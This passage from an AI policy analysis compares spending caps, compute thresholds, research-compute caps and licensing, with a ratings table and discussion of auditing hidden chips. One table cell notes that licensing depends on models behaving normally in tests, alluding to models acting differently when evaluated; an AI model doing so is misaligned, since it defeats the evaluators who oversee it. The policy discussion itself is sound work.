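The spending ceiling lets the company decide what to cut. It could end its whole safety programme and leave capabilities research untouched, which is why the range in the table is so wide. The research-compute cap prevents this and cuts capabilities spending by almost half, although it leaves the researchers' pay alone. The effect would fade as the company grew, because 15 per cent of its total compute budget would again be $3 billion once that budget reached $20 billion. At fourfold yearly growth, that would take less than nine months.

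If the largest training run takes a tenth of the research compute, it costs $300 million and uses about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That exceeds the European and Californian thresholds, but neither threshold would reduce the company's research budget. A licensing requirement would delay the $300 million run while the other $2.7 billion of experiments continued, so the company could start the run with better methods once it was approved.

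### The regimes side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of a law could change most of them.

| | Spending cap | Compute threshold | Research-compute cap | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | Dollars spent on AI research | Operations in one training run | Share of compute used for capabilities research | A model's abilities and safeguards |
| **Precision** | Low, since harmless work counts too | Medium; scale is a rough guide to danger | Medium; targets capabilities but not particular dangers | High if the tests are good |
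| **Ease of checking** | Fairly easy for companies, hard for governments | Easy for very large runs | Hard; auditors need chip counts and job records | Hard; needs expert testers |
| **Resistance to evasion** | Medium if it covers the whole group worldwide | Low for small runs and distillation | Low at first, better with strong audits | Depends on the evaluators, and on models behaving normally in tests |
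| **Durability** | Poor; chips and methods both erode it | Poor, but better than a dollar cap | Medium; research grows with total compute | Good if the tests keep up |
| **Speed** | Months if below current spending, otherwise a year or more | Immediate for a ban on new runs | Days or weeks once auditors are ready | Slow to set up, then immediate |
| **Effect on small firms** | Slight below the ceiling | Slight until cheaper chips bring them over it | Slight with a high spending test, severe for a firm with no customers | Heavy unless the law exempts them |

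The spending cap is the easiest to check, at least for private companies, but the least precise. Licensing is almost the reverse. The research-compute cap does reasonably well on most measures, but only if the auditing works, and nobody has tested the auditing on a company that wanted to cheat.

### Which rules could work together

SB 27 and Anthropic's framework already combine a financial test with a compute threshold. Companies must comply only if they meet both, which exempts those that train one large model cheaply and those that spend heavily on harmless software.

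A spending ceiling and a research-compute cap would also close each other's loopholes. A company under only a ceiling on all AI spending can move chips from serving customers to research, while one under only a research-compute cap can expand its research by increasing its total compute. If both applied to the $10 billion company, its spending on capabilities compute would stay at about $1.1 billion a year, and the amount of compute this bought would grow only as chips improved. A minimum share for safety work would stop the company from using the ceiling as a reason to cut it.

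Even without a ceiling, financial accounts could help auditors find hidden chips. At a rental price of $17,520 a year per H100, a $7.5 billion compute budget pays for about 428,000 chips. If the company's records showed jobs on only 350,000, the auditor would ask about the other 78,000. Prices vary too much between chips and contracts for the gap to prove cheating, but it would help auditors decide where to investigate.

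A research-compute cap would complement training licences by slowing the build-up of unused methods while large runs waited for approval. Governments could start with disclosure and a cap, then introduce licences once evaluators had gained experience. Leicht likewise recommends using research-input limits, safety tests and speed limits in sequence.

The Institute for Progress would make the restrictions conditional. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research were likely to cause severe risks, and at what point. Incentives to move compute and staff elsewhere would apply only if a company passed that point. This avoids slowing the industry for a danger that never appears, but it works only if the limits take effect quickly, so a research-compute cap with auditors already in place would suit it much better than a freeze on new spending.
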